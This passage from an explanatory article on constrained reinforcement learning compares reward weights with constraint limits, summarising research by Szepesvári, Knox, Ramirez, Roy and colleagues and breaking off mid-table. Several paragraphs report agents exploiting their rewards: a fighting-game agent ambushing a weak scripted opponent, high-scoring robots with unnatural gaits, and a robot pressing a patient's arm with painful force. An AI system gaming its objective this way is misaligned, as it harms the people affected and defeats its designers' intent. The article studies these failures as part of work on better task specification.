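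Constraints also violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues' example of this mistakenly treats C as infeasible, but the same three options in a different order do show the violation. A is better than C, and C is better than B. Any gamble between A and B with even a tiny chance of B breaks the constraint and so ranks below C, which means that no gamble between A and B is exactly as good as C.

Decision theorists usually treat independence as a requirement of rational preference, so one could argue that the fault lies with constraints and not with the reward hypothesis. This argument is weaker for quotas, because the designer may intend to violate independence. If a game character may look away from a marker 10% of the time, whether looking away once more is acceptable depends on how often it looks away elsewhere. The same reasoning is harder to defend when people can get hurt, since it could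 allow a robot to be rough with one person because it had been gentle with others.

### Where constraints rank

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective. One formalism ranks above another if it can express every ordering of policies that the other can, in every environment, and at least one that the other can't. Many pairs can't be ranked because each can express orderings that the other can't, as with linear temporal logic and ordinary Markov rewards.

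None of the 17 formalisms is called a CMDP, but we can work out roughly where CMDPs belong. An ordinary MDP is a CMDP with no constraints, so CMDPs can express everything a Markov reward can, and Skalse and Abate's result shows that they can express more. A rule that ranks feasible policies above infeasible ones is also a special case of what Subramani and colleagues call outer multi-objective reinforcement learning, which allows any function of a list of expected returns. CMDPs are therefore more expressive than Markov rewards and at most as expressive as outer multi-objective reinforcement learning.

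The broader formalism ranks near the top in expressive power, above temporal logic and any method that scores whole trajectories and takes the average. But constraints use only a small part of that power. Using all of it might require a separate reward for every possible transition, which could mean four million rewards with 1,000 states and four actions.

Suppose a designer wants a certain trajectory to occur at least half the time and doesn't care whether it occurs more often than that. Subramani and colleagues prove that no score for whole trajectories can express this goal, because a score high enough to encourage the trajectory would keep encouraging it after the agent had reached 50%. A limit on an average can express this goal directly. Ray and colleagues wanted safety requirements to work the same way, with no incentive to go further once the agent meets the threshold.

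### Giving the agent a larger state

All of these results assume that the reward can depend only on certain information. Some of the problems disappear if the designer adds information to the agent's state. For example, if the corridor robot's state includes which side it kept to last time, a reward for keeping to the same side again is enough. Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work by Abel and co-authors resolved the original counterexample similarly, by constructing a new state.

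An agent with memory also doesn't need to flip a coin on the patrol. It can repeat a fixed rota: base, first site, first site, base, second site, second site. This gives each place exactly a third of the time. An ordinary reward could teach the rota if the state included the agent's position in it, but someone would have to work out the rota first.

Remembering the past doesn't help in the two-state example, because the agent makes its only important choice before it has any past. The right choice depends on how much cost the agent can expect in the other situations it might have faced. McMahan handles this by adding a budget of expected cost to the state. As part of each action, the agent assigns a budget to each state it might reach next. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, can't exceed what remains of the current budget.

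In the example, the agent starts on the right 25% of the time, with a cost of −1, which allows starts on the left to add 0.25 to the expected cost. The agent starts on the left the other 75% of the time, so each of those starts can have an expected cost of 1/3. Moving right has a cost of 1, so the agent can move right with probability 1/3, and it stays with probability 2/3, as before.

This turns a constrained problem into one that ordinary methods can solve, but it makes the states and actions much more complicated, and the agent needs the transition probabilities to divide its budget. The designer also still has to supply the limit, which is now the starting budget. So the reward hypothesis holds in a weaker form, in which a suitable reward may exist once someone has built the constraint into the state.

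### Does anyone want a random policy?

Szepesvári admits that it can be hard to persuade people to accept random policies. If a website chooses at random what each customer sees, the company may struggle to explain or take responsibility for the result. The same is true of a self-driving car. Engineers can record the random numbers to reproduce a decision later, but this doesn't justify the decision to the person it affected. A video-game designer has less reason to object, and may even prefer a character that players can't fully predict.

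Banning random policies weakens the case for constraints, since some reward can make any particular deterministic policy optimal. But a weighted sum of the original reward and cost may still not be enough. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes, with a limit of six bumps an hour:

| Route | Parcels per hour | Bumps per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | 12 | 10 |

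The middle route is the best one within the limit. With a penalty of λ parcels per bump, it beats the slow route only if λ is below 0.6 and the fast route only if λ is above 1.4, so no penalty makes the robot choose it. If the designer allowed a random choice, the robot could take the fast route 60% of the time and the slow one 40%, which would deliver eight parcels an hour with exactly six bumps.

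Small examples like these exaggerate the importance of randomness. A robot with one constraint needs to choose at random in only one state. If it has thousands of states and no single one matters much, replacing that random choice with a fixed one should change its average cost and reward very little. A game character can look at a marker close to 90% of the time without choosing at random, by looking away only in some places.

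Deterministic policies are also much harder to compute. With two or more constraints, it is NP-hard even to find out whether a feasible one exists. Szepesvári explains a proof by Feinberg that uses an old puzzle: whether a network of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. Make each junction a state and each street an action, and pay the driver 1 for each departure from the starting junction. With a discount factor of 1/2, a driver who returns every N steps earns

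1 + (1/2)ᴺ + (1/2)²ᴺ + … = 1 / (1 − (1/2)ᴺ).

With four junctions, a full tour earns 16/15, while a loop of three earns 8/7. One constraint can require a return of at least 16/15 and another a return of at most 16/15. Only a full tour meets both, so a method that could always check feasibility quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

If random policies are allowed and all the signals share a discount factor, the designer can check feasibility by solving a linear program. With a single constraint, the check is simpler: find the lowest achievable cost and compare it with the limit. But McMahan notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one constraint. His approximation method also covers deterministic policies under several constraints, if the designer can tolerate slightly exceeding the limits.

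### Expressive does not mean easy to use

Even if a formalism can provably express a goal, a designer may not know how to write the goal down, and an agent may not learn it. For any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. But to write that reward directly, the designer would have to know the right action in every state, and could then program those actions without reinforcement learning.

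Constraints have similar limits. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. No single reward expresses this in every environment. A suitable reward exists for any one environment, but the designer would have to work out which states allow a return. Writing the instruction as a constraint would take the same work, because an ordinary cost, like a reward, depends only on where the agent is and what it does, not on what it could have done.

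More expressive formalisms can be harder to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can efficiently optimise the most expressive ones in their ranking in general, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and practicality to later research. So although the theorems give designers a reason to consider constraints, they don't show that using constraints will save time.

Szepesvári concludes from his example that CMDPs are genuinely different from MDPs and that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. He still advises researchers to prioritize understanding simpler problems thoroughly, because constrained methods can reuse algorithms built for a single reward, as the Lagrangian method does.

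## Why is it hard to specify a task with a weighted reward?

Most engineers want a robot or a game character that does its job and behaves sensibly along the way. Some set of reward weights would probably train one, but engineers have to find those weights, usually by guessing, training an agent, and guessing again. This process is called reward engineering, and the labour it takes is the main practical argument for specifying tasks with constraints.

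### The engineer's cycle

Roy and colleagues describe a four-step cycle. The engineer decides how the agent should behave, writes a reward whose best policy should behave that way, trains an agent, and checks what it does. If the behaviour is wrong, the engineer changes the reward and trains again. The engineer can't tell from a bad result which step went wrong, because training may fail to find the best policy even when the reward is correct. In practice, the engineer looks for any reward that makes a particular algorithm produce acceptable behaviour.

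Ubisoft gives two examples from its games. One agent learned to cross a map but kept jumping for no reason and swinging its view from side to side. Another, trained to play the fighting game *For Honor*, learned to run away and ambush its opponent. This exploited a weakness in the scripted opponent but wasn't what the designer wanted. A penalty might stop the needless jumping, but the designer has no obvious way to decide how many points to deduct for each jump.

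People normally choose such numbers by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their rewards for self-driving cars, and all eight teams that answered had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

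Booth and colleagues also tested 30 experts on a small grid world. The agent had to keep itself fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. The experts chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was significantly different from what they intended. Many had judged how good each situation was by itself, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns a large enough partial reward, the agent collects the most reward by standing at the water and drinking forever.

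The study also found that 68% of the experts had fitted their reward too closely to their chosen algorithm or its settings. Such a reward can stop working when the learning rate changes, so the engineer may have to retune the weights after an improvement unrelated to the reward.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder problem of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The participants could check their weights against pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. The six who also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert adjusted their weights 44 times on average, and the other five averaged 50 adjustments. None of these adjustments required a training run, so this version of the cycle took unusually little computation.

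Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% of the time if not. The groups were tiny, and the 20% average is misleading. Its standard error was also 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did.

### Seven, 49 and 343 training runs

Roy and colleagues measured how the search grows as a designer adds requirements. Their navigation agent earned 1 for reaching its goal, plus small rewards for getting closer. They wrote its three targets (90% for the marker, 99% each for lava and energy) as fixed penalties:

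R′ = R − w₁·(not looking) − w₂·(in lava) − w₃·(out of energy).

Each bracket is an indicator cost. Roy and colleagues tried every combination of seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes.

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
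| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. The last search used more than a billion training steps without producing a usable agent.

The number of runs grew by design, since a full grid with seven values per weight takes 7 runs for one requirement and 16,807 for five. The experiment showed that the share of successful runs also fell. But the requirements differed in difficulty too, since lava gets in the way of walking to a goal and looking at a marker hardly does. A search over the lava weight alone might also have produced few good agents, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from having more requirements and how much from having a harder one.

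Good weights may still exist between the values tested, even though 343 agents failed, because neighbouring values on the grid differed by a factor of about two on average. Roy and colleagues trained only one agent per combination, so an unlucky training run could have made good weights look bad. The agents may also have needed longer training, since Roy and colleagues later gave agents with five constraints 10 million steps. A sensible engineer wouldn't try every combination, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expertise and better search methods can partly reduce the burden. The experiment is good evidence that usable weights are hard to find blindly, but weak evidence about how long an experienced engineer would take to find them.

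Another useful test would be to train with constraints, then train again using the final Lagrange multipliers as fixed weights. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) comes close to this. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to large violations of the temperature limits. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5, which were near the learned multipliers, did much better, but the agent with adjustable multipliers still had the fewest violations.

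### Letting a language model tune the weights

Engineers can now automate some of this work. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes several rewards as code, the software trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

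According to the paper, these rewards typically far outperform ones written by people. But they are still mostly weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, with diminishing returns. Automation therefore makes the old cycle easier without changing it much, and each round still needs several training runs.

It also needs a way to score the agents, and in the paper's experiments a high score didn't guarantee sensible behaviour. Of 67 trained humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available score for walking or crawling, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

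Only two people rated the videos, and both had co-written the paper, but these failures are easy to recognise without a large panel. A limit on force would have ruled out the last one, but only if the designer had thought to include it. When a designer can already state a requirement, such as "press with less than 50 newtons", a constraint removes the need to convert it into points.

### A weight does not set a level

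Knox and colleagues show how misleading reward weights can be. Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for completing a ten-kilometre trip, loses 40 for crashing halfway, and gets 0 for staying parked. Driving scores better than staying parked as long as more than 80% of trips succeed. At that break-even point, the car completes four trips for every crash, so it drives 45 kilometres between crashes, which few people would guess from the numbers 10 and 40. Moving the break-even point to a million kilometres between crashes would take a crash penalty of about a million.

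Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published rewards. Under seven of them, a trip that ended in a crash scored higher than leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving was worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation gives only the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile, and a trained car may crash much less often.

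One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a car that has just started learning crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. The weight has to reflect how bad a crash is and also let a beginner learn, and a single number may not be able to do both. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight and raising it as the driving improves. A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero can have a similar effect, although it responds to the measured cost instead of following a schedule.

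In a position paper revised in 2026, Ramirez and colleagues argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements anywhere in deep learning. One of their three objections is that a weight sets a trade-off, so a designer who wants to keep the penalized quantity at a particular level has to search for the weight that produces it.

They illustrate the search with a neural network for recognising handwritten digits that may use at most half of its connections. Their first two penalty weights left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active. They then repeatedly tried a weight between the two that had come closest to the target from either side, and reached 50.5% on the seventh training run, which they counted as close enough. They report that a constrained method can reach the target in one run.

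Seven runs is not many, but narrowing the gap works well for a single weight and is much harder with three weights that affect one another. The example also doesn't show that missing the target matters much. Ramirez and colleagues argue that removing too many connections hurts performance, but in their results the network that kept 25.3% of its connections classified 99.97% of its training examples correctly, compared with 99.99% for the final network.

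Their second experiment shows a clearer cost. They trained a simple classifier to sort 400 points into two equal classes while giving the first class an average probability of at least 70%. They then took 20 values, zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100, and used each one first as a fixed penalty weight and then as the step size of a Lagrange multiplier. These are some of the results:

| Value | Average probability, as a fixed weight | Average probability, as a multiplier step size |
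|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 54% | 70% |
| 2.15 | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 95% | 70% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 70% |

None of the 20 weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five were the smallest, including zero, and with these the multiplier had not grown enough by the end of training. The closest weight overshot the target, reaching 75%, and classified 74% of the points correctly, while the successful constrained runs classified 84% correctly.

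Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a weight that works. The obvious one to try is 1.83, where the multiplier settled, but the designer learns that number only by solving the constrained problem, as Beja's engineer did with the cost of a machine failure. The experiment shows that many step sizes lead to the right answer, while any good weights lie in a narrow range.

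This classifier also learns from all its data at every step, whereas a reinforcement learning agent estimates its costs from a few noisy episodes, so step sizes can matter much more for the agent. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, and that raising it could sharply reduce performance. The paper's own method used a penalty factor instead, and its learning curves were almost identical for any sufficiently large value. Designers who use constraints may therefore have to search for training settings instead of weights, though a poor setting doesn't change the level they asked for.

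### When no weight works

In some problems, a finer search wouldn't help. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example:

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. With ε at 0.5, this is π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The version with a fixed penalty is to

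minimise cos x + c sin x.

The second derivative of this sum, −(cos x + c sin x), is negative throughout the interval, so the curve is shaped like a hill and its lowest point must be at one end. No weight c therefore gives π/6. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

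Even the correct Lagrange multiplier fails as a fixed weight. Its value is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 here, and with that weight the correct answer, π/6, is the worst choice in the whole interval. An ordinary Lagrangian method also fails, because it either oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at one end of the interval. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer at every limit they tested by adding the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues use to damp oscillations.

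This example carries over only partly to reinforcement learning, where an agent may be able to act at random. If it chose x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half, sin x would average 0.5, exactly at the limit, and cos x would also average 0.5, well below 0.87. Mixing the two ends is better than choosing any point between them. At c = 1 this mixture scores the same as either end, so the right policy is optimal but not uniquely so, as in Szepesvári's two-state problem. If the agent has to act deterministically, or its neural network can't represent the right mixture, then again no weight works. For most reinforcement learning tasks, then, the problem is probably more often that working weights are hard to find than that none exist.

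### The objections to constraints

Ramirez and colleagues also raise a concern about accountability. A team might train a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally, accept a small gap between them in exchange for accuracy, and report only the accuracy. This risk is real, but it comes partly from poor reporting. A team that uses penalties can still publish a target, measure the result and keep tuning until it meets the target. A constraint makes the target part of the training problem, so the team has to write it down.

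Ramirez and colleagues answer five objections to their position. They largely accept the one that matters most for task specification, that a penalty may describe the problem better. A designer may want less of something without having a particular limit in mind, or may accept more of it if performance improves. A hard limit would then impose a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable amounts that doesn't exist, so they recommend penalties or multi-objective methods for such preferences.

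Penalties are convenient because they work with standard training software. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the Lagrangian method keeps most of that software and adds little computation. Training took about 5% longer in the classification experiment and under 2% longer for the digit-recognition network. A single constrained run can therefore take much less time than a series of penalised ones.

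Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty with a little tuning can be good enough, but not when the requirement is non-negotiable, because an acceptable compromise may still violate the requirement.

They also admit that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that the remedies add more settings to tune. They argue that this calls for better constrained methods, since a penalised problem is just as noisy and irregular and adds the difficulty of choosing the weight. This argument is less persuasive for an engineer with a deadline, who has to use existing methods.

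The last objection is that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it in use. For example, a game character that meets its targets on one map may miss them on another. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties offer no better protection. This is true, but the objection still weakens the claim that a limit guarantees an outcome.

Ramirez and colleagues' rule is to use penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements, but the marker task doesn't fit neatly into either category. Nobody needs a character to look at a marker exactly 90% of the time, so the target seems to be a preference, though one with a number attached. The argument about accountability hardly applies here, but the one about tuning applies fully, because a designer who wants roughly 90% still can't tell which weight will produce it. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement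 Learning*, Roy (2024) goes further than Ramirez and colleagues and suggests constraints as the default way to specify rewards. Roy accepts that each training run takes longer, but argues that designers make up the time by retraining less often.

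## How can a task be written as constraints instead?

A designer can write a task as constraints by listing behaviours that a program can detect and deciding how often each may occur. Roy and colleagues tried this with simulated video-game characters. They started with the Lagrangian method, but it failed when they imposed five constraints at once, so they changed how it weights them against the task.

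### Limits that a designer can read

A limit is no easier to choose than a penalty weight if nobody knows what its units mean. Roy and colleagues note that researchers in earlier experiments on simulated robots had to train an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical before setting any limits. Their own method avoids this step by allowing only indicator costs.

The expected discounted total of an indicator cost is proportional to how often its behaviour occurs. Let Z be the sum of the discount factors over an episode, 1 + γ + γ² + … . The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) gives the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state-action pair, so

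J_C(π) = Z × Σ ρ(s, a) C(s, a).

C is 1 for the pairs where the behaviour occurs and 0 for the others, so the sum is the share of time in which it occurs, or its rate. The total is therefore Z times that rate. Dividing the limit by Z gives a limit between 0 and 1 on the rate itself.

In a long episode, Z is about 10 when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99. If a character may look away from a marker 10% of the time, the limit on the discounted total is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Expressed as a rate, the limit is 10% in both cases.

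In practice, Roy and colleagues measure the rate by averaging the cost over a batch of recent steps, without discounting. In their smaller environment the batch is 2,000 steps, so a 1% limit on time in lava allows 20 steps there. The networks that predict future costs still use discounting, with γ at 0.9, so a cost 50 steps ahead counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one. The policy therefore learns to reduce a somewhat different quantity from the one used to adjust the multiplier.

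A rate also depends on how long the agent takes. If a character spends 2 steps of a 50-step trip in lava, its rate is 4%. If it then stands on safe ground for another 150 steps, its rate falls to 1% and it meets the limit, even though it spent just as many steps in lava.

### Bonuses, penalties and the end of an episode

Writing requirements as indicator costs also avoids a common side effect of bonuses. Suppose reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.05 for each step on which the character looks at the marker. A character that looks at the marker all the way and arrives in 20 steps earns 2. One that stands still and looks at the marker for 100 steps earns 5, so the character learns not to finish. A penalty for looking away instead gives the character a reason to end the episode quickly, even by dying if the game allows it.

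A designer can't safely reverse a rule by changing the sign of a reward, but can reverse one written as an indicator cost C by replacing C with 1 − C. A minimum of 90% for "looking at the marker" then becomes a maximum of 10% for "looking away from the marker". Because 1 − C is still a cost, the agent never gets a bonus for dawdling.

This removes the problem with bonuses more completely than the problem with penalties. While a multiplier is above zero, each step of unwanted behaviour still reduces the agent's combined reward, so the agent can gain by ending the episode early. This incentive did no harm in Roy and colleagues' smaller environment, where an episode ends only when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time. A designer whose characters can die would need to check whether they learn to die early.

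### A complete specification

The smaller environment, called the Arena, is an enclosed space where a character has to travel from one tile to another. The tiles, the marker and the ponds of lava change places in every episode. The character can move, turn, jump and recharge its energy, but it can't move while recharging. Its full specification fits in a short table:

| Requirement | What the program detects | Limit |
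|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | Arrival at the goal tile | At least 99% of episodes |
| Watch the marker | Marker outside the field of view | At most 10% of the time |
| Don't jump too much | Character off the ground | At most 40% of the time |
| Avoid lava | Character standing in lava | At most 1% of the time |
| Don't rush | Speed above 75% of the maximum | At most 1% of the time |
| Keep some energy | Energy below the minimum | At most 1% of the time |

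A game designer could read this table and dispute its limits, but each limit applies only to what the program detects. Ubisoft complained that one of its earlier agents jumped when it didn't need to. In an article for the company, Roy and colleagues suggest a 10% limit on jumping, so that an agent can jump when necessary but not excessively. An agent that needed to jump only 2% of the time could still make many unnecessary jumps within that limit. To prevent them, the designer would have to detect whether a jump was necessary, for example by checking for an obstacle ahead.

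In a 2024 thesis, Roy found that indicators could express a wide range of requirements in practice, but acknowledged that they can't conveniently capture every aspect of behaviour. Roy's example is an agent that should play a game in an entertaining way. Nobody can measure entertainment directly, and people disagree about what is entertaining, so the designer has to substitute things that a program can count. The agent may then meet the required counts without being entertaining.

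Roy also argues that writing requirements as constraints makes designers more thorough, which reduces the risk that an agent will exploit a gap in its instructions. This is plausible, but the Arena experiments measured only whether agents met the written limits, not whether they misbehaved less in ways nobody had listed.

### Weights that add up to one

An ordinary Lagrange multiplier has no upper limit. If the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement, the multiplier keeps growing, the changes to the policy get larger, and learning can become unstable. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights add up to 1. Each constraint has an adjustable number z_k, which rises and falls as an ordinary multiplier does. A function called the softmax turns these numbers into weights:

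λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The main reward's weight is the remainder, λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K), which is the same fraction with exp(a₀) as the numerator.

With two constraints, a₀ = 0 and z = (2, 0), the exponentials are 7.39 for the first constraint, 1 for the second and 1 for the task. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79 and 0.11 on the constraints and 0.11 on the task. The first constraint counts 7.39 times as much as the reward, as with an ordinary multiplier of 7.39. The softmax therefore keeps the trade-off and shrinks the scale, much as Stooke and colleagues do when they divide by 1 + λ. One constraint can still dominate. If z₁ rose to 10, the first constraint would have more than 99.9% of the weight and the task less than 0.01%.

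The paper's formula also keeps every z_k at zero or above, so if a₀ is 0, no constraint can weigh less than the main reward. With five constraints, the reward gets at most a sixth of the total weight, even when the agent comfortably meets every limit. An ordinary multiplier would fall to zero in that case. The two pairs of fixed weights that worked in the grid search gave the marker weights of only 0.10 and 0.25, so this version could not reproduce either pair. A designer can avoid the restriction by choosing a larger a₀ or letting z_k go negative.

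Roy and colleagues tested the softmax by imitating a requirement that an agent takes a very long time to learn. For 7.5 million steps, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. They then replaced this with a feasible requirement for the last 2.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the impossible requirement kept growing until the agent's predictions of future cost became wildly wrong and its performance collapsed. With the softmax, the weights and prediction errors stayed bounded.

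The comparison was only with multipliers that could grow without limit, so simpler remedies, such as a cap on each multiplier, might have worked too. The softmax keeps learning stable but doesn't help the agent make progress, since an impossible constraint can still take nearly all the weight. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* and acknowledge, as a limitation of their method, that a single constraint no policy can meet may stop progress on the others. They add that even with indicator costs, it is unclear how to choose limits that a single policy can meet all at once.

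### Getting the agent to do the task

In most of their experiments, Roy and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. They first imposed the five limits on behaviour one at a time. After 3 million steps, the agent could generally reach its goal while respecting the limit. The limit on jumping hardly slowed it down, but the limit on lava made the task considerably harder.

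They then imposed all five together and trained for 10 million steps, with five training runs for each version of the method:

| Version | Reaching the goal | The five limits |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Learned very quickly | Met none |
| Five constraints | Failed | Met |
| Five constraints and a required success rate | Learned | Met |
| The same, with a bootstrap constraint | Learned much faster | Met |

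The agent with no constraints went to the goal at full speed, jumping constantly, wading through lava and running out of energy. The agent with five constraints stood still in most episodes. Standing still is an easy way to meet all five limits, because a stationary agent can watch the marker, recharge, and stay out of the lava.

Staying motionless was not the best feasible policy, because later agents met the same limits and earned more reward by reaching the goal. The specification was therefore sound, and the training had got stuck. A designer who saw only the motionless character could not have known this, because an agent may look much the same when its limits are incompatible with the task.

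On the project's website, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) offer two explanations. First, the requirements interfere with one another. For example, a character has to jump to cross lava, but the limit on jumping discourages it from jumping enough to discover this. Second, neural networks forget, so as the agent learns to meet one limit, it loses some of its ability to meet another. It therefore never stays within all the limits long enough to work on the task.

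The softmax adds to the problem because raising any constraint's weight leaves less weight for the main reward. Roy and colleagues therefore made success a constraint too. The character must reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes, and the weight on success rises while the success rate is below that threshold. With this added constraint, the agent learned the task within the five limits.

Learning was still slow, because success is a rare event at first. An agent that never reaches the goal gets no indication that it is getting closer. The main reward does give this information, with a small payment for each step towards the goal, but by then its weight may be tiny. Roy and colleagues' solution is to let the main reward borrow the weight of the success constraint whenever that weight is larger:

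weight on the main reward = max(λ₀, λ_success).

They call a success constraint used in this way a bootstrap constraint. Adding one with z = 2 to the earlier example makes the exponentials 7.39, 1 and 7.39 for the constraints and 1 for the task, a total of 16.78. The task's own weight is now 0.06, but the success constraint's weight is 0.44, so the main reward gets a weight of 0.44 too. Once the agent reaches the required success rate, the weight on success falls and the main reward eventually goes back to its own weight, so training continues to improve the return.

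The bootstrap constraint lets the agent break its limits for a while as it learns the task, but it leaves the limits unchanged. Roy and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Calian and colleagues, which turns some constraints into softer preferences if the agent can't satisfy them after a certain time. The designer also has to choose the success rate that the bootstrap constraint requires. A high rate gives the task high priority, but a rate that the agent can't reach within the other limits could cause the deadlock that the constraint is meant to prevent. If the rate is low, the constraint only helps the agent get started.

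Another way to keep constraints from stopping the agent learning the task is to introduce them later. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022) also makes the weights on the reward and the constraints add up to 1, but starts every multiplier at zero. The multipliers begin to change only when the agent has succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes, so the constraints never take effect if the agent never passes that threshold. This method is simpler than a bootstrap constraint, but the agent first learns the task without regard to the limits and may then have to unlearn much of what it has learned.

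### A larger world

Roy and colleagues next tried the full method in OpenWorld, a map with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. They dropped the limit on speed, kept the other four, and tightened the one on lava from 1% to 0.1%. They also lowered the required success rate from 99% to 80%. Training took up to 50 million steps, and the agent learned to reach its goals within the limits.

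This is useful evidence that the method works outside a small arena, since the map was much closer to a commercial game. It is weaker evidence about the separate parts of the method, because the OpenWorld experiment didn't include an agent with fixed penalties or one without the bootstrap constraint. It therefore can't show how much either change mattered there. An 80% success rate is also much less demanding than 99%, since the character can fail one trip in five.

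The method still has settings to choose. In their article for Ubisoft, Roy and colleagues write that they moved to OpenWorld without changing the settings for the multipliers, but the tables in their paper list different ones:

| Setting for the multipliers | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| Steps between updates | 2,000 | 1 |
| Steps averaged to measure each rate | 2,000 | 5,000 |

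The multipliers' learning rate was 600 times smaller in OpenWorld than in the Arena, but updates came 2,000 times as often, so the multipliers could move roughly three times as far over the same amount of experience. Somebody still had to choose these numbers, and the paper doesn't measure how much a poor choice would hurt.

The designer also has to give the agent the information it needs. In the Arena, the agent's 53 inputs included how often it had shown each behaviour so far in the episode and how much time remained, so it could tell when it had nearly used up an allowance. Some methods in earlier sections similarly add a budget or a multiplier to the agent's state. Knowing the counts and the time remaining may have made the limits easier to meet, but Roy and colleagues did not test the agent without these inputs.

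### How strong is the comparison with fixed weights?

The Arena results suggest only that an agent can still do its job when several readable requirements are imposed together. The result doesn't depend on one learning algorithm, since Roy and colleagues repeated the final Arena test with TD3, another algorithm that reuses stored experience, and that agent also performed well within the limits. The Arena code is public, so other researchers can check the results.

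Each check by Roy and colleagues used too few episodes to distinguish a 97% success rate from the required 99%. They ran 10 episodes for each of the five trained agents, or 50 in all, and an agent with a true success rate of 97% would get through 50 episodes without a failure about one time in five. They ran a check every 20,000 steps, and combining several late checks would give a better estimate. The rates for lava and energy are easier to measure, because every step of an episode counts towards them.

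The comparison with reward engineering was not quite even, because the constrained agents had more requirements than those in the grid search and trained for over three times as long. Roy and colleagues did not run other constrained algorithms, such as CPO or a PID-controlled multiplier, on the same specification, and they did not time any designers. On the website, they say that a designer can shape an agent's behaviour "in just a few tries". That would be far fewer than 343 training runs, but it describes their own experience with a method and a test that they built.

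Girgis and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison on NAVSIM-v2, a public driving benchmark. Two of them had worked on the earlier paper, so the test is not independent, but they did not create the benchmark. They trained a model to plan the next four seconds of driving from a road scene. They turned three requirements into indicator costs, each with a limit of 1%: the car must not be at fault in a collision, leave the drivable area or drive in the wrong direction. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities.

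They compared this with two sets of fixed weights. One treated all four terms equally. For the other, they looked at the model's existing weaknesses and put 80% of the weight on staying in the drivable area, where it did worst. They also tried PPO-Lagrangian. On 450 difficult real scenes, the results were:

| Training | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
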